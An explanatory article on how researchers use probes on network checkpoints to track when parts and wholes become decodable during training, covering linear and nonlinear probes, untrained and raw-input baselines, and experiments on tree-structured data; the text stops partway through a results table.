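# When Parts and Wholes Become Decodable During Neural Network Training

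## What does it mean to decode a part or a whole from a network?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The list that a layer computes for one input is called an *activation*. Many networks compute a separate activation for every token of a text (a word or a fragment of one) or every patch of an image (a small square of it). Each layer's computation depends on the network's weights, which start out random and change in many small steps during training. Developers often save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, along the way.

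The entries of an activation have no meanings assigned in advance. To find out whether activations carry some property, such as whether a photograph contains a wheel, researchers train a second, much smaller model, called a *probe*, to predict the property from them. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) defines a probe as a supervised model that finds the best mapping between a system's activations and a set of target features, within limits the researcher places on the form of the mapping. Neuroscientists had applied the idea to brain recordings for years before several groups brought it to artificial networks around 2016. One of those groups, Alain and Bengio (2016), compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, because probes measure the network without changing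 it.

Researchers can build a timeline of what a network learns by fitting probes to successive checkpoints. The timeline gives evidence about whether networks encode parts (strokes, patches, words) before the wholes they make up (objects, scenes, phrases), and whether they encode the relation between parts and wholes at all.

This question predates probing. In *Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks* (1988) and *Mapping Part-Whole Hierarchies into Connectionist Networks* (1990), Hinton asked how a network could represent a tree of parts and wholes without the pointers that an ordinary program uses to link a record to its components. In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021), he proposed GLOM, an imaginary system that the paper does not implement. Every image location in GLOM has vectors for several levels at once, such as a nostril, a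 nose, a face and a person, and all locations on the same face settle on the same face vector. These islands of identical vectors represent the tree.

### From a checkpoint to a curve

Write *h* for an activation with *d* entries. A *linear probe* for a yes-or-no property computes a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant,

$$s(h) = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b,$$

and predicts "yes" when the score is positive. For a property with several possible values the probe computes one such score per value, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: softmax(*Wh* + *b*), in Alain and Bengio's notation. Fitting the probe means choosing *W* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability that the probe gave to the correct answer). This is a convex problem, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the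 best.

A *nonlinear probe* can also combine entries with one another. The simplest common design puts one hidden layer between the activation and the scores:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_2\,\sigma(W_1h + b_1) + b_2\big).$$

Here σ is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the effect of one entry on the score depend on the value of another, unlike in a weighted sum.

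With either probe, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Load a checkpoint and freeze it, so that fitting the probe cannot change the network.
2. Run labelled inputs through the network and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Fit the probe on most of the recorded pairs of activation and label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the pairs held out.
5. Load the next checkpoint and repeat with a fresh probe, since training may have moved the property to other entries of the activation.
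6. Plot held-out accuracy against training step.

The held-out data in step 4 guard against memorisation. A probe with enough weights can fit its own training examples whatever their labels, and Alain and Bengio warn that its results would then be meaningless. The first layers of Inception v3, an image network they studied, produce a few million numbers per image, so they fitted their probes to a random subset of those numbers. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a typical recent method. It fits a separate probe at every layer, with 80% of the data for fitting and 20% for testing. One of its probes predicts the stack depth in a string of nested brackets, which is the number of brackets still open. The fitting method is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

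A property is *decodable* when a stated kind of probe predicts it from activations, on held-out data, better than a stated baseline. The kind of probe matters because a low score from a linear probe may mean that the activations lack the property or only that no weighted sum recovers it. The baseline might be the score from always guessing the most frequent label, the same probe's score on a randomly initialised network, or its score on a control task with random labels. A high score against a good baseline shows only that the information is available. Whether the network's later layers use it is a separate causal question, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses.

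The *onset* of a property is the first checkpoint at which the probe passes a chosen accuracy threshold. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) applies four linear probes to each of 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B, a language model with published checkpoints. The onset is at step 1,000 for a probe that separates sentences differing in one morally loaded word ("betrayed" against "greeted"), step 5,000 for a probe for moral meaning that depends on how words combine, and step 6,000 for a syntax probe.

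The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so an onset at step 1,000 means only that the change happened somewhere in the first 1,000 steps. Across random seeds, the onset of the combination probe ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000, so its lead over the syntax probe looks unreliable. The early onset of the single-word probe is clearer, though the paper presents it only as a measure of how fast morally loaded vocabulary becomes linearly separable.

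The size of the test set also matters. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) applies an onset threshold of 0.6 across layers, with 8 to 16 test examples per category. It notes that even a perfect 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 0.79. With so few examples, chance may strongly affect how early or late an onset appears.

### Parts, wholes and membership

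Suppose a photograph shows a bicycle leaning against a parked car. A researcher could attach three quite different labels to it:

- **Part presence:** does this patch show a wheel?
- **Whole identity:** which object does this region show, a car or a bicycle?
- **Membership:** does this particular wheel belong to the car or to the bicycle?

Success on one of these does not imply success on another. A network could encode that the picture contains wheels, a car and a bicycle without encoding which wheel belongs to which vehicle. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) gives an example. If a network has one set of entries for colours and another for shapes, a red apple beside a green pear and a green apple beside a red pear both activate "red", "green", "apple" and "pear". Every feature can be decoded, but not which colour goes with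 which fruit. Encoding which features or patches belong to the same object is called *binding*, and it can be tested with membership labels.

A membership probe can also target the part's role. Hinton observed that a part-whole relationship involves the part, the whole, and the role the part plays in the whole. The words "tap" and "pat" have the same letters in different roles. A probe for "this word contains a P" has the same target for both words, so only a probe for "this word begins with P" helps to tell them apart.

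Scores on these targets can differ widely. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) tested two image models designed to divide a scene into objects and the objects into parts. On photographs with annotated parts, the models located only about 2% of those parts. Where a model had located a part and also had a match for its parent object, it assigned the part to the correct parent 96 to 98% of the time, which the localisation score doesn't measure. But this membership score covers less than 1% of all the annotated parts, so on its own it would make the problem look nearly solved.

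Part-whole structure also differs from *taxonomy*, in which one category is a kind of another, as a car is a kind of vehicle. In a taxonomy, the specific label implies the general one, so if a probe can identify an animal's species, a researcher can get the label "animal" by merging the species labels. Merging part labels doesn't give the whole, because a wheel is not a kind of car and may come from a bicycle. If a network separated animals from vehicles before it separated dogs from cats, that would be evidence about how it learns a taxonomy, but not about whether paws become decodable before dogs.

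The layers of a network also form a hierarchy, which descriptions of deep learning often conflate with the part-whole hierarchy by placing edges in the early layers, object parts in the middle, and objects at the end. Alain and Bengio probed a trained image network, ResNet-50, for the category of the main object. Probes after its first block of layers were wrong on 94% of validation images, and probes after its last block were wrong on 31%, with an almost unbroken decline in between. The category was thus generally easier to decode from deeper layers. But these results come from a single finished network, so they don't show the order in which it learned. They also don't show that early layers encode parts, because every probe had the same target.

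Larger wholes also don't always sit in later layers. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained transformers (the design behind current language models) to complete sentences from an artificial grammar that generates each sentence from a hidden tree. Parley then probed a checkpoint from each stage of learning for the variables in the tree. Late in training, the middle of the network encoded the most abstract variables, while the latter half refined the prediction of the final token. A probing study can therefore vary either training time or layer depth while holding the other fixed.

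### A whole that a probe can assemble by itself

A small example shows why the choice of "whole" matters. Suppose an input has two slots, each holding part P or part Q, so the four possible inputs are PP, PQ, QP and QQ. Suppose also that the activation has only two entries, *a* and *b*. Entry *a* is 1 if the left slot holds P and 0 if it holds Q, and *b* does the same for the right slot. This network encodes the parts perfectly and nothing else.

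The whole "both slots hold P" is linearly decodable with 100% accuracy, because the linear score *a* + *b* − 1.5 is positive only for PP. The score is 0.5 for PP, −0.5 for PQ and QP, and −1.5 for QQ. But the probe, rather than the network, combined the two slots by adding the two parts and applying a cut-off. The same method works for any number of parts if each has a weight of 1 and the cut-off is half a unit below the number of parts. So when a whole only requires that all its parts be present, a successful linear probe cannot show that the network represents the whole as anything beyond its parts.

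A delay between decoding the parts and decoding the whole can mislead for a similar reason. Suppose that at some checkpoint a probe names the part in each of two slots correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. It then names the full combination correctly 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. With an onset threshold of 85%, the parts count as decodable and the whole does not, but this lag comes from multiplying the two accuracies and not from any difference in how the network treats parts and wholes.

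Now take a different whole, "both slots hold the same part", which is true of PP and QQ. No linear probe on *a* and *b* can decode it. Any such probe gives an additive score, in which each slot makes its own contribution whatever the other slot holds:

$$s(x,y) = f(x) + g(y) + c.$$

Add the scores of the two inputs with matching parts, and then the scores of the two with differing parts:

$$s(PP) + s(QQ) = f(P) + f(Q) + g(P) + g(Q) + 2c = s(PQ) + s(QP).$$

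The scores for PP and QQ have the same total as the scores for PQ and QP, whatever the weights. But a correct probe would need positive scores for PP and QQ and scores of zero or below for PQ and QP, which would make the first total positive and the second zero or negative. So no choice of weights works. The argument also covers larger activations if each is the sum of one vector for the left slot and one for the right, because a weighted sum of the activation's entries is still one term for the left slot plus one for the right.

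The best that a linear cut-off can do here is three inputs out of four. The score for "both are P" gets PP, PQ and QP right and fails only on QQ. With the four inputs equally frequent, that is 75% accuracy where guessing would give 50%, and it involves no comparison of the slots whatever. (Logistic regression would do worse still. Its cross-entropy is lowest with all weights at zero, which leaves it at chance.)

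Adding a product term removes the obstacle, because the score 2*ab* − *a* − *b* + 0.5 is 0.5 for PP and QQ and −0.5 for PQ and QP. A probe with a hidden layer does equally well without an explicit product. Two ReLU units computing max(0, *a* − *b*) and max(0, *b* − *a*) are both 0 when the slots match, and one of them is 1 when they differ, so subtracting their sum from 0.5 gives the same scores.

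The network can also compute the product itself. If a layer has an entry equal to *ab*, a linear probe on that layer can decode sameness. Decoding sameness linearly is more informative than decoding a checklist whole, because it requires activations that go beyond a sum of separately encoded parts. Membership has the same form. If each of two patches belongs to object A or object B, they belong to the same object when their two slots hold the same label. Greff and colleagues list same-or-different judgements about shapes among the relations that neural networks had struggled to learn up to 2020.

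### Training makes information accessible

In the two-slot example, the pair (*a*, *b*) fully determines whether the parts match, but a linear probe cannot extract that information. Something similar is true of real networks at every checkpoint.

Let *X* be the input, *Y* a label that the input determines, and *Aₜ* the activation of some layer after *t* training steps. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *X*) measures how far knowledge of *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, for an observer with unlimited computing power. Since *X* determines *Y*, it equals the whole of that uncertainty, *H*(*Y*). The network computes *Aₜ* from *X* and has no other source of facts about *Y*. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that processing cannot add information, and so

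$$I(Y; A_t) \le I(Y; X) = H(Y).$$

No layer, at any checkpoint, can hold more information about the label than the raw input does.

A layer holds exactly as much information as its input if it never gives two different inputs the same activation, because some function, however complicated, can then recover the input from the activation. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument about the language model BERT in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They assumed that different sentences always receive different activations, and concluded that BERT's activations contain as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this assumption for transformers that predict the next token. If the initial weights come from a continuous random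 distribution and the network's components are smooth in a certain sense, then with probability one any two different prompts produce different activations at the last token. This is true at initialisation and after any finite number of gradient-descent steps. They also made billions of comparisons across six language models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

For such a network, the last-token activation is complete before training begins and stays complete, so a rising probe curve cannot mean that the activation has gained information about the label. Training changes how accessible that information is. However, storing numbers at low precision can make distinct activations coincide. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no exact collisions, but the separation between the closest activations could shrink a great deal with long contexts and coarse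 rounding. The theorem does not cover image networks that use ReLU or pool neighbouring patches, which can permanently discard details. In those networks, training may affect how much information survives, though never more than the input contains. If a network reads from left to right, a probe on a mid-sentence token also has no access to the words that follow.

All this counts against using the most powerful probe available. Pimentel and colleagues show that a stronger probe always gives a better estimate of mutual information, but that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and none about the network. Ivanova and colleagues explain that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". An unrestricted decoder could identify objects from the retina's signals, but this would not show that the retina recognises objects. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the extreme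 example of assigning every sentence a unique serial number. The number has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's activation has, but is far less useful.

So what a study measures depends partly on how it limits the probe. Most studies use linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums. Ivanova and colleagues call a linear probe a reasonable stand-in for what later layers can extract, but they caution that it does not model those layers faithfully, because most steps between layers are nonlinear.

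Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave accessibility a formal definition. Choose a family 𝒱 of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes. Let *H*_𝒱(*Y* | *A*) be the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of the family achieves when it receives the activation *A*, and *H*_𝒱(*Y* | ∅) the lowest that it achieves without it. The usable information is the difference:

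$$I_{\mathcal V}(A \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid A).$$

If the family contains every possible predictor, this measure is ordinary mutual information. If the family is restricted, computation can increase the measure. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which carries all the information in the plain text but is almost useless to a reader until someone decrypts it.

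In the two-slot example, which is the smallest possible case, the activations (*a*, *b*) and (*a*, *b*, *ab*) both carry one bit of ordinary information about sameness when the four inputs are equally frequent. A linear probe can use zero bits from (*a*, *b*), where its best weights are all zero, and one bit when the activation also includes *ab*.

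## How much can a probe decode before training starts?

A timeline of probe accuracy begins at step 0, when the network's weights are still random. Many probes already do well at this point, especially probes for parts, so a probe's later success may not come from training.

### Features in untrained image networks

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, fitted linear probes to the upper layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50 before and after training. Both are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every location of an image. The study used two sets of synthetic images. In the Navon images, small copies of one letter form the outline of a different, large letter, such as an H made of Ts. The small letters are the parts and the large letter is the whole; the paper calls them "texture" and "shape". Each Trifeature image shows one of ten shapes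 in one of ten textures and one of ten colours.

Before the networks had any training, the probes identified colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. Shape was the next easiest to decode, then texture. On the Navon images the probes had 23 letters to choose from, so chance was 4.3%. Their accuracy was more than 60% for the small letter and for the large letter from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and about 25% for each from ResNet-50. These scores may be slightly too high, because Hermann and Lampinen picked each probe from 36 combinations of settings by its accuracy on the validation images, but that could not explain AlexNet's gap of more than 55 points above chance.

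Training a network to classify one feature made that feature more decodable, unless it was already at the ceiling. The other features became less decodable than in the untrained network, though they stayed above chance. For example, in a network that learned to name the small letters, the large letter was harder to decode after training than before. Decodability can therefore fall during training, and researchers who don't probe the network at step 0 could mistake what remains of its initial decodability for something it learned.

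When two features both predicted the label perfectly, the one that was easier to decode before training was also easier to decode afterwards. In the trained networks, colour was much more decodable than shape, and shape was more decodable than texture. In some AlexNet layers, training with colour and shape left shape less decodable than it was at initialisation, even though shape predicted every label.

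### Digits and words

Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, found the same problem in arithmetic, using transformers trained to read the digits of a whole number *n* and write those of the next number in its Collatz sequence (*n*/2 if *n* is even, 3*n* + 1 if it is odd). The probed model used base 8, so the remainder of *n* after division by 8 is the last digit. The remainder after division by 16 (*n* mod 16) also depends on whether the second-to-last digit is odd.

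The first digit of the output, however, can depend on the last digit of the input, because carries can travel the whole length of the number. In base 8, 169 is written 251 and its successor, 508, is written 774. The number 171 is written 253 and its successor, 514, is written 1002. Changing the last input digit from 1 to 3 changes the first output digit from 7 to 1.

The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on the raw digits and on the transformer's encoder, the half that reads the input. The raw digits are represented with one yes-or-no entry for each digit value at each position. Total carry depth is another target that combines several digits.

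| Probe fitted to | *n* mod 16 | Total carry depth | First digit of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw digits | 1.000 | 0.863 | 0.607 |
| Untrained encoder | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.852 |
| Encoder at step 2,000 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| Encoder at step 160,000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

A probe can decode the remainder perfectly from the digits alone, so a perfect score on a trained model isn't evidence that training had any effect. Probe accuracy for the first output digit does change during training. Gomezjurado Gonzalez also probed Pythia-160M, a small language model with published checkpoints. When the model still had random weights, probes already decoded the last digit perfectly, and their accuracy was between 0.73 and 0.94 for two remainders that depend on the last two digits.

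Particular words can play the same role as the last digit. In Olmo 3 7B, a larger language model, the direction from the average activation on harmless prompts to the average activation on harmful ones already separates the two kinds of prompt near initialisation, with an AUROC of about 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Rewording the test prompts to avoid the vocabulary of the examples used to fit the direction lowers the early AUROC to roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Much of the initial separation therefore seems to come from information about individual words, which an untrained network can pass along without representing harm.

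### Why random weights preserve so much

A random layer multiplies its input by a matrix of random numbers and then applies a function such as ReLU. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, proved that such layers keep different inputs apart. Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, found a sign error in one of the theorems and corrected the bound. For inputs *x* and *y*, a random matrix *M*, the ReLU function ρ and a small error δ, a sufficiently wide layer satisfies, with high probability,

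$$\tfrac14\lVert x-y\rVert^2-\delta \;\le\; \lVert\rho(Mx)-\rho(My)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \tfrac12\lVert x-y\rVert^2+\delta.$$

The squared distance between two inputs therefore shrinks to between a quarter and a half of its original value. For similar inputs it is close to a half, because ReLU sets about half of the random units to zero and preserves the difference in the rest. A probe can compensate for the shrinkage itself with larger weights.

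The correction also matters because the original theorem implied that random layers pull similar inputs together more strongly than dissimilar ones, which would amount to sorting inputs into classes without training. Gulcu and Güngör showed the opposite. Random layers keep the input's layout roughly intact but don't organise it by category.

Random layers squeeze directions together. Two inputs 90 degrees apart leave a wide random layer about 71 degrees apart, according to the angle formula in the same work, and further layers narrow the angle again. This may partly explain why accuracy fell through the final, fully connected layers of the untrained AlexNet, though Hermann and Lampinen had also made those layers very narrow.

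The design of a network helps as well. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small neighbourhood and keeps the outputs in the same spatial order, so whatever it preserves about a patch stays near that patch's location. Transformers and ResNets have residual connections, which add each block's output to its input. After *L* blocks the activation is

$$h_L = h_0 + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_L,$$

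where *h*₀ is the vector that entered the first block and *f*₁ to *f_L* are the blocks' contributions. With random weights the contributions behave rather like noise on top of *h*₀, which remains in the sum.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) measured how much geographic information a linear probe can still decode after trained embeddings pass through random blocks. It kept Pythia-160M's trained token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first block, and gave every block random weights. The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of named places. It accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates from the embeddings alone and about 38% after all the random blocks.

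### Why this favours parts

A part's label usually depends on one patch or token, and a random network preserves that information in roughly its original form. Decoding a whole that depends on how parts combine requires a feature that combines them, such as the product *ab* that made sameness linearly decodable in the two-slot example. A random layer contains such products only by chance, so a probe needs a great many random units to assemble the right one.

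*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) relates the functions a linear readout can fit to the number of random units it reads. Suppose the input has *d* entries and the readout sits on *N* random units. If *N* lies between *d*^ℓ and *d*^(ℓ+1), and not too close to either, the readout can effectively fit only polynomials up to degree ℓ. Degree 1 covers weighted sums of single entries, degree 2 adds products of pairs, and degree 3 adds products of triples. For an input with 1,000 entries, the readout would need on the order of a thousand random units for weighted sums, a million for pairs and a billion for triples. The result concerns a single random layer and large *d*, so these figures are only rough guides for a deep network.

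Another experiment by Hermann and Lampinen is consistent with this. They trained a small network on inputs of 32 zeros and ones. The inputs contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum can extract, and a hard feature, which depends on whether two entries differ. The hard feature is the two-slot sameness problem with the answers reversed. Before training, a linear probe on the last hidden layer decoded the easy feature with about 75% accuracy (chance was 50%) but could not decode the hard one. The network learned the easy feature first, even though the hard one predicted the label better (90% against 65%).

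Convolution also limits how far apart the combined entries can be. *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* (2021) analysed a kernel method that stands in for a very wide convolutional layer with a linear readout. If the filters cover *q* neighbouring entries, the method can represent every sum of terms that each depend on one such neighbourhood, and no other function. With *q* = 3, it can represent the product of the first three entries but not the product of the first and the fiftieth. For 100 two-valued entries, the functions it can represent form a space of 401 dimensions, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for all functions. Deeper layers take input from larger regions, but with random weights they still mix distant parts haphazardly.

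A probe can still decode some wholes at step 0, including the large Navon letters. These letters are probably decodable because AlexNet's last convolutional layer keeps a coarse map of the image. A weighted sum over that map can work as a template, adding evidence for an H wherever an H would have strokes. The images placed the letters at only five positions, which makes templates easier to use. A whole that depends on how parts relate to one another, wherever they are, should be much harder to decode.

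Older results on sentences show the same pattern. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) fitted nonlinear probes to recurrent networks that turn a sentence into one vector. For one design with random weights on top of pretrained word vectors, a probe could already identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained with 88.8% accuracy. Training the network to translate English into French lowered this to 58.3%, but raised accuracy at identifying the sequence of main phrases in the sentence from 71.8% to 81.9%, and the depth of its grammatical tree from 46.2% to 51.7%.

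The word score also kept rising from one epoch of translation training to the next (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but it ended 30 points lower than it was with random weights. A plot that started after the first epoch would omit the random-weights score, so the network would appear to be steadily learning which words are in the sentence.

### The two baselines

A timeline needs an *untrained baseline*, which is the score of the same probe, on the same layer and data, in a network of the same design with random weights. It also needs a *raw-input baseline*, the score of the same kind of probe on the pixels, digits or word counts themselves. The raw-input baseline shows how much of the label the probe can assemble without any network, and the untrained baseline also includes whatever the architecture contributes by chance. (Random labels, as used in control tasks, check something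 else, namely how much a probe can learn by itself.)

One random network is not enough, since its score depends on the draw. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares a trained network with *B* random copies and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

One test compared probes on the trained BERT model with probes on 100 copies that had random weights. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, the difference was detectable only in the middle layers. The sentiment test used just 1,000 sentences, so it may have missed a modest gain, and the trained model's advantage did grow towards the later layers. A layer that fails the test can still carry the information,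 because random layers pass on about as much.

Researchers also have to decide which weights to randomise. Randomising all of them reproduces the model at the start of training. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest, as in the experiment with place names, isolates what the later blocks add. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) trains the embeddings on the probing task, with random blocks above them. It calls information about who did what to whom "decodable" if a probe can read it, and "emergent" only if the pretrained model clearly beats this baseline.

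For text, the usual raw-input baseline is a linear classifier on word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily. This baseline can be strong. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe on layer 11 of a language model was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a description expressed. Chance was 10%, but word counts alone gave 54.6%. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts reached an AUROC of 0.83 for sentiment, and activations reached 0.97. The paper attributes the difference to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine.

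The best raw-input classifier is sometimes an unexpected one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried to predict whether a prompt was unsafe from single words, word pairs, short character sequences, or prompt length alone, and the character sequences did best. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a probe as evidence about a model's internals only if it beats the strongest baseline that doesn't use the activations, and reports the difference in percentage points.

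### Reading one curve with and without baselines

Suppose a researcher probes the arithmetic network only at steps 2,000 and 160,000, with the onset threshold set at 0.9. All three targets pass at step 2,000, so the researcher would naturally conclude that the network learned them long before it began to give correct answers for new numbers, at around step 44,000.

The remainder and the carry depth already pass the 0.9 threshold in the untrained encoder, so their onsets don't occur during training. Only the first output digit crosses the threshold during training, somewhere in the first 2,000 steps. That onset depends on the choice of threshold. At 0.85, the first digit also passes in the untrained encoder, and the carry depth passes even in the raw digits.

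Comparing the encoder with the raw digits shows where the first digit's score comes from. At step 2,000 the probe scores 0.939 on the encoder and 0.607 on the raw digits, a gap of 33 points. About 25 of those points were there at initialisation, presumably because randomly mixing a handful of digits yields many useful combinations. Training had added about 9 points by step 2,000 and added another 6 by step 160,000.

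Since the targets start from different levels, it also helps to ask what share of the untrained encoder's errors training has removed by step *t*:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}_t - \text{accuracy}_0}{1 - \text{accuracy}_0}.$$

At step 2,000, this measure is 59% for the first digit and 41% for carry depth, so carry depth comes second, whereas it came first with the threshold of 0.9. The reversal is tentative because it is based on one trained network, and accuracies varied between probe fits with a standard deviation of up to 0.016.

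For the remainder, the share is zero divided by zero, because accuracy is perfect from the start and cannot improve. Gomezjurado Gonzalez also ran a more sensitive test, which counts how many labelled examples a probe needs. For the remainder after division by 8, probes needed about as many examples on the trained encoder as on a random one. For the first output digit, a few hundred examples were enough on the trained encoder, while accuracy on the random encoder was lower at every number of labels tested.

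## In data built as a tree, are parts learned before wholes?

Annotators who label the parts of photographs and everyday sentences have to decide where a phrase ends or whether a hubcap belongs to a wheel, and their mistakes end up in the labels used to train a probe. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the data from a tree. A program picks a symbol for the top of the tree, called the root, and replaces it with two or three new symbols according to rules that it drew at random beforehand. It then replaces each new symbol in the same way, and after a fixed number of rounds the symbols in the bottom row, called the leaves, form a "sentence". The network receives only the leaves, but the researcher knows every hidden symbol above them and so has an exact label for every part at every level.

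The researcher can also calculate the best possible predictions. In the trees of *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), each sentence has only one possible set of hidden symbols, which a parser can recover from the bottom up. An algorithm called belief propagation then gives the exact probability of every possible next token.

"Parts before wholes" can mean three things in such an experiment. Small units may become decodable, or start to affect the network's predictions, at earlier checkpoints than large ones (order in time). A finished network may encode small units in earlier layers than large ones (order over layers). Or the network may need fewer training examples to learn small units (order in data). None of these orders implies another. For example, a network could learn the top of a tree last and still encode it in an early layer, because training changes all the layers at once. Order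 in time and order in data are easy to confuse, since a network that never sees the same sentence twice gets new data with every training step.

### Removing the upper levels of a tree

*How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) measures the order in which a network learns by comparing its predictions with those of an ideal predictor given only part of the tree. In each of the tree's four rounds of branching, every symbol produces two children, so each sentence has 16 leaves. A table *M* gives the probability *M_abc* that parent *a* produces left child *b* and right child *c*. The vocabulary's four symbols can form 16 ordered pairs. Each parent can produce four of them, and no two parents share a pair, so a pair of children always identifies its parent.

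The researchers then "filtered" the data by removing the structure above a chosen level *k*, where level 0 is the root and level 4 the leaves. They drew the 2^*k* symbols at level *k* independently, given the root, and generated the rest of the tree below them as usual. Each symbol kept the probability it has in the full tree for that root, but symbols at level *k* no longer shared ancestors below the root. With *k* = 0, the tree is complete. With *k* = 2, the sentence consists of four blocks of four leaves, and the blocks share only the root. With *k* = 3, it consists of eight pairs of leaves that share only the root, and with *k* = 4, each leaf depends on the root alone.

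Belief propagation supplies the ideal predictor for each version. It passes evidence up the tree and then back down. On the way up, the evidence *m* for each possible parent symbol is

$$m(a) \propto \sum_{b,c} M_{abc}\, m(b)\, m(c),$$

which adds up the ways in which *a* could have produced its two children, weighted by the evidence for each child.

These predictors can disagree. Suppose the hidden symbol A produces PQ with probability 0.75 and QP with probability 0.25, while B produces PP or QQ with probability 0.5 each. The left leaf is P and the right leaf is missing. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the parent is A with probability 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6, so the missing leaf is probably Q, and a predictor that uses only the pair answers Q. But if the rest of the sentence shows that the parent is B, the missing leaf must be P, and a predictor that uses the whole tree answers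 P.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on sentences from the complete tree, with two tasks: naming the root and filling in a missing leaf. In both tasks, the network's predictions first came closest to those of the predictor for *k* = 4, then *k* = 3, 2 and 1 in turn, and finally the complete tree. The network learned to name the root within about ten passes through the data, but needed about a thousand to fill in missing leaves well.

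Tests on filtered sentences led to the same conclusion. As a network learned to predict the root, its accuracy first rose on every version of the data, then fell on the most heavily filtered sentences, presumably because the network had begun to rely on long-range patterns that those sentences lack.

The network therefore learns short-range structure before long-range structure, but it can predict the root, the largest whole, before training ends. The predictor for *k* = 4 estimates the root by adding up the evidence from each leaf separately. A network that matches it can already predict the root better than chance, without using any of the units between the leaves and the root. The network learns to use the full arrangement last.

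These comparisons concern outputs, so they show which regularities affect the network's predictions at each point in training, but not how its activations encode the hidden symbols. The main results also come from a single random table *M*, though transformers behaved much the same with other tables on the root task.

### Decoding the ancestors of a token

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) did probe for the hidden symbols, in much longer sentences. They wrote seven grammars with seven levels each, from the root at level 1 to the tokens at level 7. Each symbol has two or three children, so a sentence can have up to 729 tokens, though most have between 200 and 350. The five hardest grammars have only three symbols at each level below the root. Because the same few symbols recur throughout a sentence, a short stretch of tokens rarely shows how to group them. The networks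 used the 12-layer design of GPT-2 small, an early language model. They were trained for 100,000 steps to predict the next token in fresh sentences, without being given the trees.

The targets were each token's ancestors, meaning the symbols above it on each level. Since a left-to-right network has not seen the rest of the phrase when it reaches the token, Allen-Zhu and Li used a probe that collects information from every position:

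$$G_i = \sum_{r}\sum_{j} w_{r,i\to j}\, f_r(E_j).$$

Here *Eⱼ* is the last-layer activation at position *j*, and each *f_r* is a linear function. The probe had 16 sets of weights *w*, one for each function. These weights depend only on the positions *i* and *j*, not on the tokens there, so the probe is still linear in the activations.

Allen-Zhu and Li also repeated the probing every 2,500 training steps. They don't say which grammar they used for this, but the final accuracies match those for the hardest one. The table shows accuracy in percent for the standard GPT-2 design, along with the untrained baseline for that grammar. Level 6 is just above the tokens, and level 2 is just below the root.

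| Probe fitted to | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |
| Step 2,500 | 99.5 | 84.2 | 57.2 | 59.9 | 68.7 |
| Step 10,000 | 100 | 96.1 | 83.4 | 66.1 | 70.3 |
| Step 50,000 | 100 | 97.5 | 93.3 | 84.4 | 80.5 |
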